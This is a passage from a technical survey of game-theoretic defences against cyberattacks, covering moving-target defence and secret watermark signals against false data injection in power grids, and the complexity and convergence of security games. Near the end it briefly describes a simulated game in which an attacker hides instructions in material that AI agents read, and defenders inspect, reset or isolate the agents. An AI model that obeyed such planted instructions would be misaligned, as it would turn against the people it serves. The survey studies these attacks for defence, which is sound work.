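|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 0.8% | 4.37% |
| Heavy | 7 | 9.85% | 9.85% |

When demand was light, many lines carried so little power that cutting them would have done no real harm. On a daily generating bill of \$1 million, using the game would save \$35,700. When demand was heavy, every line needed protection and the game saved nothing, so the operator's bill would be almost 10% higher when electricity is already expensive to supply.

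In both cases the equilibrium was a fixed set of lines, so the benefit came from working out which lines were worth protecting, not from randomising. The defender could choose from only five of the 128 sets that seven devices allow, each containing the one before. EXP3 and Lemke–Howson reached the same answer, but the test used a constant learning rate and set $\gamma_t$ and $\beta_t$ to zero, and the proof of convergence does not cover these settings.

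Calculating the payoffs took 1.3 seconds for the 14-bus grid. For about 10,000 pairs of actions on the 118-bus grid, it took 270 seconds, or 600 seconds with the nonlinear equations. That is fast enough to change the line settings every hour, but the 118-bus calculation covered only 50 of the more than four quintillion defences that 62 devices allow. The researchers also left cuts to several lines out of the game, because nearly all of the 100 combinations they simulated changed the readings far more abruptly than normal shifts in demand do.

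### Attackers who know which lines change

The loop rule works against hidden cuts but protects much less well against false data alone. Sun, Esnaola and Poor (2024) prove in *Stealth Attacks Against Moving Target Defense for Smart Grid* that an attacker who knows which lines the operator alters can stay hidden without knowing the new reactances. The attacker shifts the estimated angles at both ends of each altered line by the same amount. This adds no false flow on those lines, so their new reactances make no difference.

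On the 14-bus grid, altering seven lines puts seven conditions on 13 unknown angles, which leaves the attacker at least six independent ways to falsify the estimate. To rule out such attacks, the altered lines must connect every bus. That takes 13 of the 20 lines in this grid, and between 63% and 73% of the lines in the five grids that Sun and colleagues examined. When the operator altered fewer than 40% of the lines at random, such an attack was always possible.

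Even changing the reactance of every line would not expose all false data on the 14-bus grid. The old and new models each allow a 13-dimensional set of flow patterns on 20 lines, and two such sets must overlap in at least 26 − 20 = 6 dimensions. False data in the overlap fit both models, although an attacker who doesn't know the new reactances could find them only by luck. *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) likewise finds that some network structures can never be fully protected, and that larger reactance changes hardly ever reduce the number of dimensions open to hidden attacks. Larger changes do make other attacks easier to detect through the noise, as in the two-meter example.

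### Attackers who learn

Some control centres may add neural networks to detect false data that the residual test misses. An attacker who can study such a network can adjust the false data slightly until it passes both checks. To counter this, Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, train ten varied networks, combine their votes, replace the networks regularly and make small changes in reactance. On the 14-bus grid, this combination detected almost every attack at very little operating cost.

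| Defence | Attacks detected | Extra operating cost | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks | 94.2% | None | 64 minutes |
| Large reactance changes | Over 99% | 1.6% | None |
| Ten networks and small reactance changes | Over 99% | 0.1% | 26 minutes |

Small reactance changes without the networks detected only 2% to 9% of attacks across three test grids, and four kinds of fixed detector caught none. But the fixed detectors faced an attacker who kept probing their current settings, while the attacker in the combined test knew only the settings from before the latest change. The advantage of the moving defence therefore depends on changing the settings faster than the attacker can learn them.

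Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, tested the defence against an attacker who has time to learn. Methods that calculate a single best setting tend to choose almost the same one whenever demand is similar. An attacker who collects readings over many changes can train a neural network on them and construct false data that fit. In simulations on the 118-bus grid, detection fell as the attacker gathered more readings, and it fell fastest when the operator always used the calculated optimum.

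Xiao and Weng's alternative generates five good settings for each level of demand and picks one at random, which slowed the decline the most. It gives each setting the same probability rather than using probabilities from an equilibrium. Against an attacker who knew only the original grid, their settings detected 98.5% of attacks, compared with 95.7% for the standard optimisation. Each setting took 0.6 seconds to produce instead of 19.5. The tests allowed false alarms 5% of the time, which would mean 36 false alarms an hour with new readings every five seconds.

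*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that shuffles the identity labels on sensor readings instead of changing line settings, so that false data meant for one sensor are assigned to another. A reinforcement-learning program selects which labels to shuffle. Against an attacker that also learned and could see the defender's configuration, fewer than 2.6% of attacks stayed hidden, and the detection rate was above 92%. The attacker could not see the secret key that the control centre uses to restore the labels. If an attacker steals that key while the defender is shuffling only a few labels, more attacks can stay hidden than with no shuffling.

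## False data injection: testing devices with secret signals

Changing line settings requires control of the grid and an accurate model of it, and a virtual power plant has neither. Such a plant is a firm that controls many small energy devices, such as customers' solar panels and batteries, and sells their combined output. The firm can measure power and voltage at its own devices, but the local utility may not share the grid's layout. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that doesn't need the layout. The firm makes small secret changes to some devices' output and checks whether the expected voltage changes appear at others. The method detects attacks but doesn't repair their effects.

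### Why the signal is secret

Stuxnet, the program that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings before each attack and replayed them in a loop while it damaged the machines. In *Dynamic Watermarking*, Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016) develop a general defence against such deception. The equipment that controls the plant adds a small random signal to its commands and checks that the reported readings respond to it. A replayed recording fails this check because it was made before the signal was sent. They prove that, under certain conditions, any distortion added by malicious sensors that stay undetected must have an average power of zero, even if every sensor is malicious. The proof assumes a linear system with known behaviour and a secure communication network.

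The attacker may know how the defender generates the signal. In *An Online Detection Framework for Cyber Attacks on Automatic Generation Control* (2017), which applies the idea to power stations, the signal's probability distribution is public and only its actual values are secret.

Two earlier studies used small energy devices to create the signal. *Perturbation-Based Diagnosis of False Data Injection Attack Using Distributed Energy Resources* treats a sensor reading as authentic if it contains the signal, and tests this on a simulated 69-bus grid. *Sequential Perturbation-based FDIA Detection using DERs for Unbalanced Distribution System* adds a method for choosing the cheapest set of devices. Both use a grid model to calculate the expected response, whereas Algikar and colleagues estimate it from measurements.

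### The statistical detector

For small changes, the voltage response is roughly linear:

$$\Delta V = x_p\,\Delta P + x_q\,\Delta Q + e,$$

where $\Delta P$ and $\Delta Q$ are the secret changes in active and reactive power and $e$ is noise. Active power does useful work, while reactive power mainly supports the voltage. The firm estimates $x_p$ and $x_q$ by least squares from data recorded in normal operation.

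Suppose a secret pattern is expected to change a neighbouring device's voltage by 0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.2 volts. The detector multiplies each observed change by the expected one and adds the products. Observed changes of 0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and 0.2 give a score of 0.16. A replayed recording with changes of 0.1, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1 gives 0.02.

Let $v$ be the expected pattern and $\sigma$ the typical noise in one reading. The score $T$ then follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma\lVert v\rVert$. Its average is $\lVert v\rVert^2$ if the signal is present and zero if an attack has removed it. Algikar and colleagues set the threshold at

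$$\gamma = z\,\sigma\lVert v\rVert + \tfrac12\lVert v\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for a false-alarm setting of 0.05. The detector reports an attack when the score is at or below $\gamma$. Writing $r = \lVert v\rVert/\sigma$ for the signal-to-noise ratio and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, we get

$$P(\text{normal operation recognised}) = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{r}{2} - z\right), \qquad P(\text{attack detected}) = \Phi\!\left(z + \tfrac{r}{2}\right).$$

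The first formula agrees with the paper's. For the second, the paper prints $1 - \Phi(z + r/2)$, which is the probability of missing the attack. This expression should be subtracted from 1. As printed, it gives 0.4% instead of 99.6% at a ratio of 2.

The table compares the paper's threshold with the standard one, which omits the term $\tfrac12\lVert v\rVert^2$.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Attacks detected, paper's threshold | Normal operation recognised, paper's threshold | Attacks detected, standard threshold | Normal operation recognised, standard threshold |
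|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 26% | 95% | 64% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 64% | 95% | 99% |
| 6 | Over 99.99% | 91% | 95% | Over 99.99% |

In the paper, a "false alarm" means finding the signal during an attack, which is usually called a missed attack. The setting of 0.05 therefore doesn't limit alarms in normal operation, and because the threshold has an extra term, it doesn't make the missed-attack rate 5% either. With one test every five minutes, a ratio of 2 would cause about 213 unnecessary alarms a day, and a ratio of 6 about 25. Tripling the ratio requires a signal three times as strong or nine times as many readings.

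These detection rates also assume that an attack removes the signal completely. But the paper's formula for false data adds an error to the true voltage, which still contains the signal. An attacker who adds a constant 5 volts to every reading would leave the signal intact, so this test would probably miss the attack.

### The game over attacker types

The detector only tests for the signal, while the game covers who might be attacking and how strong the next signal should be. An attacker's profile consists of aggression, stealth, and the type, timing and steepness of the attack. The attacker may falsify voltage readings, alter the commands sent to devices (a man-in-the-middle attack) or block fresh readings (denial of service). An attack's strength is its maximum size multiplied by aggression × (1 − stealth), so an attacker with aggression of 0.8 and stealth of 0.5 uses 40% of the maximum.

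The firm commits to a signal $a_D$ and the attacker responds with $a_A$. Their payoffs are

$$U_D = (1+k_1\rho)\,p(a_D,a_A)\,R(a_A) - (1-k_2\rho)\lVert a_D\rVert^2,$$

$$U_A = I(a_A) - \hat p(a_A) - k\,C(a_A).$$

Here $p$ is the chance of detection, $R$ is the reward for catching an attack, and $\rho$ is the firm's vigilance, which makes detection more valuable and signals less costly. The attacker's payoff rises with the impact $I$ and falls with the estimated chance of detection $\hat p$ and the cost $C$. The firm must choose the numbers in these formulas in advance. Algikar and colleagues give disturbances in reactive power the greatest weight because they can spread and cause a voltage collapse.

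The firm updates its beliefs about the profile after each episode:

1. It collects the detector's confidence, its detection probability and a label for the type of attack.
2. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that treats similar cases as likely to have similar results, scores how well each profile explains this evidence. Evidence about an attacker with aggression of 0.6 therefore also affects the score for 0.7.
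3. A sampling method called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws profiles in proportion to their probability.
4. The firm summarises the samples by their average and spread, which become the starting belief for the next episode.

The firm then chooses the signal with the highest average payoff, weighted by these beliefs. Step 4 handles types crudely because it averages their numbers, which run from 1 to 3. A firm that had ruled out type 2 and thought types 1 and 3 equally likely would still get an average of 2.

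The attacker's payoff $U_A$ doesn't depend on $a_D$, so the defender can't deter attacks by committing to a stronger signal, although commitment can deter attackers in other Stackelberg games. The attacker can react to the signal only indirectly, through detection results from earlier episodes.

The defender's payoff also leaves out false alarms. By the corrected formula, the chance of detecting an attack is about 95% when the signal is close to zero, because the detector then reports an attack 95% of the time, whether or not there is one. Raising the ratio to 2 adds less than five percentage points, so a stronger signal raises the payoff only if catching attacks is very valuable. With the formula as printed, a stronger signal would always lower the payoff.

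### Learning how strong to make the signal

The final choice belongs to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It sees recent voltages, their variability and the vigilance factor, along with the game's recommended signal $a_D^*$. Its reward for a signal $a$ is

$$A(a) - C(a) - \lambda_D\lVert a - a_D^*\rVert^2 - \lambda_\rho\,\rho\,\lVert a\rVert^2.$$

$A$ rewards the policy when the detector finds the signal, and $C$ penalises disturbance to power and voltage. The third term penalises departures from the game's recommendation. For example, the policy might otherwise choose a strength of 1 when the game's recommendation is 2. If departures from 2 are penalised three times as heavily as equal departures from 1, the best compromise is 1.75. The last term discourages the use of devices that may be under attack. It counteracts the game, because higher vigilance lowers the penalty on signals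 in the game but raises it in this term.

Training doesn't require labelled past attacks. In operation, the firm runs the trained policy, the detector and the belief update, and recomputes the game's recommendations only when its beliefs have changed substantially. Algikar and colleagues consider this fast enough for decisions every five minutes.

Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games*, combined the two methods more tightly. After every simulated step, their algorithm updates the estimated long-run payoffs and solves a Bayesian Stackelberg game based on them. This solution is the policy, so the learner can't override it. They proved that the algorithm converges to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium in games with finitely many states and actions.

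They tested it on a web application that moved between four configurations to evade three types of attacker, who had 351 possible attacks between them. A defender that learned without anticipating the attacker's replies sometimes got stuck in a cycle, because each time it switched to a more promising configuration, the attacker switched too. In those cases it did worse than one that moved at random. The combined method avoided this and took about 150 seconds per trial.

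### The existence theorem and the utility bound

Algikar and colleagues prove that their game has a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium for any belief the firm holds, provided that the possible actions are bounded and the payoffs are continuous. There may be several equilibria, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the software will find one. Algikar and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the learning process converges.

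A second theorem limits the average gap between the firm's equilibrium payoff and what the learned policy earns:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\text{gap}| \le L_\theta\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma} + \frac{L^2}{\lambda_D}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ measures the firm's uncertainty about the attacker. The constants $L_\theta$ and $L$ measure how sharply payoffs change with the attacker's profile and the firm's signal. If $L_\theta = L = 1$, $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma = 0.04$ and $\lambda_D = 10$, the average gap is at most 0.3.

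The bound applies to the policy's payoff against the average attacker under the firm's own beliefs, so it doesn't protect the firm if those beliefs are wrong. If the firm became certain of the wrong profile, the bound would fall to 0.1, however badly the firm did in reality. Increasing $\lambda_D$ also tightens the bound, but only by making the policy follow the game's recommendations more closely.

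The proof also assumes that the policy maximises its reward exactly and that the reward changes gradually with the signal. The reward as written breaks the second assumption, because $A$ jumps when the detector's score crosses the threshold. Averaging over the noise would smooth the jump, but the proof doesn't do this.

### Results on the 13-bus and 123-bus feeders

Algikar and colleagues simulated two standard test feeders (local networks that deliver power to customers), with seven devices on the 13-bus feeder and 62 on the 123-bus feeder. They trained the policy with two standard algorithms, TD3 and PPO, each with and without the game. The baselines were a third learning algorithm (SAC), random signals of fixed strength, two neural networks trained to recognise a normal response, and three conventional tests for unusual readings.

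When each test used only one type of attack, the game-guided methods detected about as many attacks as the baselines or more. During training, the signals shrank by a factor of about ten with no loss of detection. The detection rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is measured only during attacks. A detector that raised the alarm constantly would score 100%, and a weaker signal mainly causes more false alarms, which the rate does not count.

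In the harder tests, the type of attack changed over time and the defender had to identify it. The table shows macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three attack types. Guessing at random among equally common types would score about 0.33. In the "changing attacker" tests, the attacker's typical profile drifted. In the "changed grid" tests, the researchers rerouted part of the feeder after training.

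| Feeder and test | TD3 alone | TD3 with game | PPO alone | PPO with game | Random signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-bus, changing attacker | 0.571 | 0.650 | 0.625 | 0.572 | 0.606 |
| 13-bus, changed grid | 0.608 | 0.699 | 0.652 | 0.591 | 0.670 |
| 13-bus, both | 0.620 | 0.714 | 0.670 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| 123-bus, changing attacker | 0.513 | 0.696 | 0.664 | 0.649 | 0.502 |
| 123-bus, changed grid | 0.520 | 0.717 | 0.630 | 0.586 | 0.498 |
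| 123-bus, both | 0.520 | 0.717 | 0.632 | 0.587 | 0.517 |

TD3 with the game had the highest average score in every test, but it led the best method without the game by only 0.03 to 0.09. A lead that small could be due to chance, because the standard deviations across the ten runs were 0.07 to 0.26 for the methods in the table. Adding the game improved TD3 in all six comparisons but made PPO worse in all six, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that it consistently beats learning alone. The clearest gain was for TD3 on the 123-bus feeder, where TD3 alone was the weakest of the three learning algorithms.

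Random signals did better than PPO with the game in all three 13-bus tests, so much of the benefit on a small feeder seems to come from simply having a secret signal. The conventional tests scored between 0 and 0.27, but they check for unusual readings and aren't designed to tell types of attack apart.

It is also unclear why TD3 improved. On the 123-bus feeder, the game led TD3 to choose stronger signals, which raised the signal-to-noise ratio by 0.14 decibels, or about 1.6%. By the detector's formula, that would improve recognition of normal operation by at most about one percentage point, yet macro-F1 rose by 0.18. Algikar and colleagues attribute the rise to the clearer signal, but better beliefs about the attacker or differences in training could matter more.

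For several methods, the "changed grid" and "both" results are identical to three decimal places, including the standard deviations. The drifting attacker apparently made no difference in those runs, so they provide little evidence about how the methods handle both problems at once. The paper doesn't claim that the method would still work after larger changes to the grid. After a major rerouting or a sudden change in demand, the firm would have to measure the voltage responses again.

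### Attacks the tests leave out

Algikar and colleagues tested simple versions of false data, altered commands and blocked readings, but not replayed recordings, coordinated attacks on several devices or attackers who try to cancel the secret signal. They outline how the game could include coordinated attacks, but calculating the attacker's best response could then become too slow. The simulations also omit ordinary communication delays and lost messages, either of which could make the signal disappear without an attack.

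*DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) tested secret signals against replay attacks on a physical motor of the kind used in machine tools. Its method also combines reinforcement learning with Bayesian beliefs, but does not use a game. It keeps the signal weak in normal operation and adjusts it as the estimated probability of an attack rises. On the motor, that estimate reached 1 within five readings of the start of the replay. In a separate test on an emulated controller, a version rewarded only for confident detection used about 130 times as much signal energy, which shows why the reward has to take signal energy into account.

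Some attacks on small energy producers are obvious without a secret signal. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) describes coordinated attacks on more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025. The attackers damaged controllers' firmware and deleted system files. The grid operator lost communication with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, although they kept producing electricity. The farms would also have failed to answer a secret signal, but the operator needed a way to restore control more than it needed another alarm.

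## How well the methods scale and converge

A security game can be hard to solve for three reasons. There may be too many strategies to list, as with the trillion or so ways to place detectors on a 20-link network. Players may not see the whole state, so a strategy has to cover every possible series of observations. And when payoffs come from a simulator, each payoff takes many runs to estimate. A method that reduces one of these problems often doesn't help with the others.

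### Games with known payoffs

The table shows how hard each kind of game is to solve when the defender knows its rules and payoffs. For games in which each player moves once, difficulty is measured relative to the size of the full payoff table. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but no known method finds one in polynomial time. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-hard ones.

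| Game | Difficulty | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, one move each | Polynomial time | Filtering DDoS traffic, changing power-line settings |
| General-sum, one move each | PPAD-complete | Alarm game, detector placement in simultaneous play |
| Stackelberg | Polynomial time | Detector placement when the attacker observes the defence |
| Bayesian Stackelberg | NP-hard | Secret signals for virtual power plants |
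| General-sum stochastic, state visible | At least as hard as general-sum | Tracking information flows |
| Stochastic, state partly hidden | PSPACE-hard with a fixed number of steps | CyGym, Hammar and Stadler's intrusion response |

FlipIt doesn't fit into the table because players choose among infinitely many schedules.

In a zero-sum game, the defender only has to find the action probabilities with the best worst-case payoff, which linear programming does quickly. In a general-sum game, each player's probabilities depend on the other's payoffs. Linear equations would give these probabilities if the defender knew which actions each player uses at equilibrium, but finding those actions is hard. With 20 actions on each side, there are about a trillion possible combinations, although good algorithms rarely check them all.

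The calculation is easier when the defender commits to a strategy first. In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed that the defender can solve one linear program for each attacker action and pick the best result. Each program finds the best probabilities for the defender's own actions among those that make that attacker action the attacker's best response.

This shortcut scales poorly when the attacker may be one of several types, because the defender then needs a separate program for every combination of the types' responses. In the web application that Sengupta and Kambhampati tested, three types of attacker had a total of 351 attacks. If these were split evenly, with 117 per type, there would be about 1.6 million combinations. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this version of the problem, known as the Bayesian version, is NP-hard.

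### Large strategy sets and hidden states

A polynomial-time method is little help if the payoff table is enormous. A Stackelberg game is easy to solve from its payoff table, but Lin and colleagues prove that finding the best randomised detector placement for the defender to commit to is NP-hard in the size of the network, as is finding the defender's best single placement against a randomising attacker. Similarly, linear programming could easily handle every possible defence on the 14-bus power grid, but not on the 118-bus grid.

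Some methods use the structure of the problem to avoid listing every option. Bhargav and colleagues choose each sensor's direction separately, and Moothedath and colleagues inspect only a minimum cut. These shortcuts work only if the payoffs have the required structure.

Hidden information adds strategies even when there are few actions. A defender who sees either an alert or no alert in each of 30 steps needs a strategy with an action for each of about a billion possible histories. If the attacker's strategy is fixed, the defender can replace the history with a probability for each possible state, but the number of states doubles with every machine that could be compromised. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best reply is PSPACE-complete even for one player in a game of limited length. If the game has no fixed end, no algorithm can determine in every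 case whether a strategy achieves a given payoff.

Hammar and Stadler's three-state model avoids most of this difficulty. CyGym's strategies use only recent observations, so the search may miss a better strategy that uses older evidence.

### The exponential time hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which researchers had used to estimate how long many hard problems must take. ETH concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. It held that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm takes time

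$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

for $m$ conditions, which eventually grows more slowly than ETH allowed. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. Both companies produced computer-checked proofs.

None of the difficulty classes in the table relied on ETH. An NP-hardness proof shows that a polynomial-time method for one problem would give one for every problem in NP, so no such method exists if P ≠ NP, which is still an open question. Lin and colleagues' proofs are of this kind. PPAD-completeness similarly implies that a polynomial-time method for one problem would give one for every problem in PPAD.

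The results that lost support give more precise lower limits on running time. For example, the obvious way to find $k$ mutually connected points in a network of $n$ points is to check about $n^k$ groups, and ETH implied that no method could do much better. In game theory, Braverman, Ko and Weinstein used ETH in 2015 to argue that finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest total payoff takes roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps when each player has $n$ actions. These limits may still be true, as Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity, but they now need a different justification.

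The refutation does not make any of the defences faster to compute. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat the methods practical solvers already use.

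The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists algorithms that solve mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. However, researchers usually study these games with players who take turns and see the whole state, so the algorithms may not help a defender who cannot see the intruder.

### What convergence means

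An algorithm's average behaviour can converge even if its latest choices never settle. This happens in the game of matching pennies under fictitious play, where each player responds to the record of the other's past choices. In a security version of the game, a defender checks one of two servers and an attacker strikes one. The defender wins 1 from the attacker if they choose the same server and loses 1 otherwise. At equilibrium, both players choose each server with probability one half.

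In the table, both players start with server A, and a player who is indifferent repeats the previous choice.

| Round | Defender checks | Attacker strikes | Defender's checks on A so far | Attacker's strikes on A so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | A | B | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | A | B | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | B | B | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | B | B | 60% | 20% |
| 6 | B | B | 50% | 17% |
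| 7 | B | B | 43% | 14% |
| 8 | B | A | 38% | 25% |

The defender keeps checking B until round 13, when A's share of all checks so far is only 23%. The defender then checks A for 18 rounds, B for 26 and A for 34. Each run is about eight rounds longer than the last but makes up a smaller share of all rounds so far. A's share is 68%, 37% and 60% at the end of these three runs, so it is approaching 50%.

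A defender should therefore use the average probabilities and draw a server at random each time. Using the latest choice would mean checking the same server for dozens of rounds, and an attacker who noticed would win every time. Even the averages converge slowly, with exploitability still about 0.2 after 91 rounds. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 40,000 rounds.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages in fictitious play converge to equilibrium in every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many actions. General-sum games have no such guarantee. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley described a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2, the loser gets 1 and a tie gives both players nothing. From some starting points, each run of the same choice is longer than the last by a roughly constant factor, so the averages never converge.

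The security methods also differ in whether the average strategies or the strategies themselves converge. Hammar and Stadler used a form of fictitious play in a zero-sum game, where there is good reason to expect the averages to converge. The guarantee for EXP3, the learning rule in the power-line game, also applies to average probabilities. For RL-ARNE, the flow-tracking method, Sahabandu and colleagues proved that the strategies themselves converge, but only for graphs without loops.

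An algorithm may also converge only to an approximate equilibrium. Double oracle reaches an exact one in a finite game if it finds the true best reply at every step. RGR and the reinforcement-learning methods used in CyGym may miss the best reply, so they aren't guaranteed to reach an exact equilibrium. Low exploitability is therefore convincing only if it was measured with a thorough search for new attacks.

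All these proofs assume that both players follow certain rules, which a real attacker need not do. Even against such an attacker, an equilibrium strategy for a zero-sum game caps the defender's losses once it has been computed, but fictitious play does not cap them while the defender is still learning during real attacks.

### Choosing which payoffs to simulate

The number of payoffs to simulate grows with the product of the two players' strategy lists, so each new strategy adds more work than the last. When each side has 14 strategies, adding one more to each creates another 29 pairs. Lanier and colleagues reduce the work with regret-weighted payoff sampling (RWPS). Regret is the most a player could gain by changing strategy alone. RWPS simulates the payoffs most likely to affect regret and predicts the rest:

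1. Train several small neural networks on all the payoffs measured so far. Use their average prediction for each missing payoff and the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty.
2. Solve the game repeatedly with different plausible values for the missing payoffs, and average the resulting probabilities for each strategy. Add a little weight to every strategy in case the estimates have wrongly ruled it out.
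3. Score each missing payoff by multiplying the probabilities of its two strategies by its uncertainty.
4. Simulate the payoff with the highest score. In 15% of cases, choose one at random instead.

The random choices matter because the neural networks receive only a short description of each strategy. Two strategies can have the same description but very different payoffs, so a method that relied on the description alone might never test the dangerous one.

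RWPS deliberately leaves some predictions inaccurate, which makes the standard error bound uninformative. If $\tau$ is the largest error in any payoff, that bound says that the exploitability of an exact equilibrium of the estimated game is at most $2\tau$. Lanier and colleagues instead weight the errors by the probabilities with which players use each strategy. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the estimated minus the true payoff when the defender uses strategy $i$ and the attacker uses $j$, with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_j$. The defender's regret is then at most

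$$\max_i\left(-\sum_j q_j\Delta_{ij}\right) + \sum_{i,j}p_iq_j\Delta_{ij} \;\le\; 2\max_i\sum_j q_j|\Delta_{ij}|,$$

plus any error made in solving the estimated game. The same formula applies to the attacker, and the larger regret is the exploitability.

Suppose the attacker uses one strategy 90% of the time, another 10% of the time and a third never. If the errors in the defender's payoffs against these strategies are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.5, the old bound is 1, which is the whole range of payoffs. The weighted version on the right of the formula is 0.046. The version on the left also accounts for the direction of the errors. If the model overestimated every payoff by 0.1, the old bound would be 0.2 but the left-hand version would be zero, because the defender's strategies would still rank in the same order.

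In 240 runs on three artificial games, the new bound was four to six times tighter on average. However, calculating it requires the true payoffs, which a defender using RWPS doesn't have. The paper's conclusion wrongly suggests otherwise. A separate guarantee uses only simulated payoffs but is much looser. In two of the games, it guaranteed only that exploitability was at most about 0.94, when the actual figures were 0.017 and 0.038. Lowering that limit to 0.05 would take 32,640 runs, about 18 times as many as simulating every payoff four times.

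Lanier and colleagues also show which payoffs are sufficient. If the defender has $n_D$ strategies and uses $s_D$ of them at equilibrium, and the attacker has $n_A$ and uses $s_A$, the number of payoffs needed is

$$n_Ds_A+n_As_D-s_Ds_A.$$

With 21 strategies on each side, that is 80 of the 441 payoffs if each player uses two strategies, but 360 if each uses 12. RWPS therefore helps most when the players use few strategies at equilibrium.

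The next table shows exploitability as a fraction of the payoff range after 12 rounds of adding strategies. Minimum-regret-first search is an older method of choosing which payoffs to simulate. In Colonel Blotto, players divide soldiers among several battlefields.

| Method | Simulation runs | Simple artificial game | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
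| Random selection without the prediction model | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Simulating every payoff | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

About 62% of the improvement over random selection came from predicting missing payoffs, and 38% from choosing better payoffs to simulate. RWPS did slightly better than simulating every payoff in the simple game, though the difference could be due to chance, and clearly worse in Colonel Blotto.

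On CyGym, RWPS reached the lowest exploitability after simulating one new payoff, while random selection and minimum-regret-first search had to simulate most of the 11 missing payoffs. RWPS did almost as well when it chose payoffs at random, so most of its advantage came from the predictions.

The other main test used the Agentic Network Security Game, in which the computers are AI agents. An attacker hides instructions in material the agents read, and the defender can inspect, reset or isolate the agents. RWPS again needed one new payoff to reach the lowest exploitability, compared with four when it chose payoffs at random, so the choice of payoffs mattered more in this test.

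These tests involved only six or seven strategies on each side, and RWPS started with most of the payoffs already measured. The tests also measured exploitability only against those strategies, so they show that RWPS can save simulations, but not that the resulting defence would withstand a newly trained attacker. On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, RWPS did no better than simpler methods because random variation between runs was larger than the differences between strategies.

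### Networks with thousands of devices

RWPS reduces the number of payoffs to measure but doesn't make it easier to find new strategies in a large network. In the CyGym paper, Lanier and Vorobeychik describe their solution method as scalable to large networks, but in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026), they say that combinations of device-level actions still created a bottleneck. Their new method, MetaDOAR, adds a filter that selects which devices to consider.

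For each device, a small neural network combines an identifier, the number of connections, whether the player can see the device and whether the attacker controls it. MetaDOAR scores this description against the player's current observations and searches for actions only on the highest-scoring devices. With $M$ devices, where $M$ is at least 10, the shortlist contains

$$k = \alpha\lceil\log_{10}M\rceil$$

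devices, where $\alpha$ is a setting chosen in advance. Going from 10 devices to 20,000 makes the shortlist only five times as long. MetaDOAR also stores the estimated values of actions and reuses them where the network has not changed.

MetaDOAR earned higher payoffs on large simulated networks than the methods Lanier and Vorobeychik compared it with. At 20,000 devices, competing methods ran out of memory or took orders of magnitude longer to choose an action.

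The main risk is that the filter leaves out an important device. Lanier and Vorobeychik prove that if the value of the chosen action is always within $\varepsilon$ of the best action's value, the total loss is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on future payoffs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.1 at each step could therefore add up to a loss of 10. They also assume that a player can work out the hidden state from past observations, but doing so is one of the main difficulties in detecting an intruder.

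MetaDOAR filters the attacker's choices as well as the defender's. A defence could therefore look strong in training because the filter excluded the device a real attacker would use. Testing the defence against an attacker trained without the filter would help reveal this, although such training may be practical only on smaller networks.

### The largest problems solved

The sizes below count different things, so they cannot rank the attack types by difficulty.

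| Attack | Largest reported problem | Type of solution |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 20,000 simulated devices, using MetaDOAR | Approximate, with no guarantee that it is close to equilibrium |
| Denial of service | 20 strategies per player in Wright and colleagues' simulations | Equilibrium among the listed strategies, with estimated payoffs |
| Persistent threats | 30 components and four attack stages, in Moothedath and colleagues' 2018 study | Local correlated equilibrium |
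| False data injection | 123-bus feeder with 62 devices, in Algikar and colleagues' study | Learned policy, with no proof of convergence |

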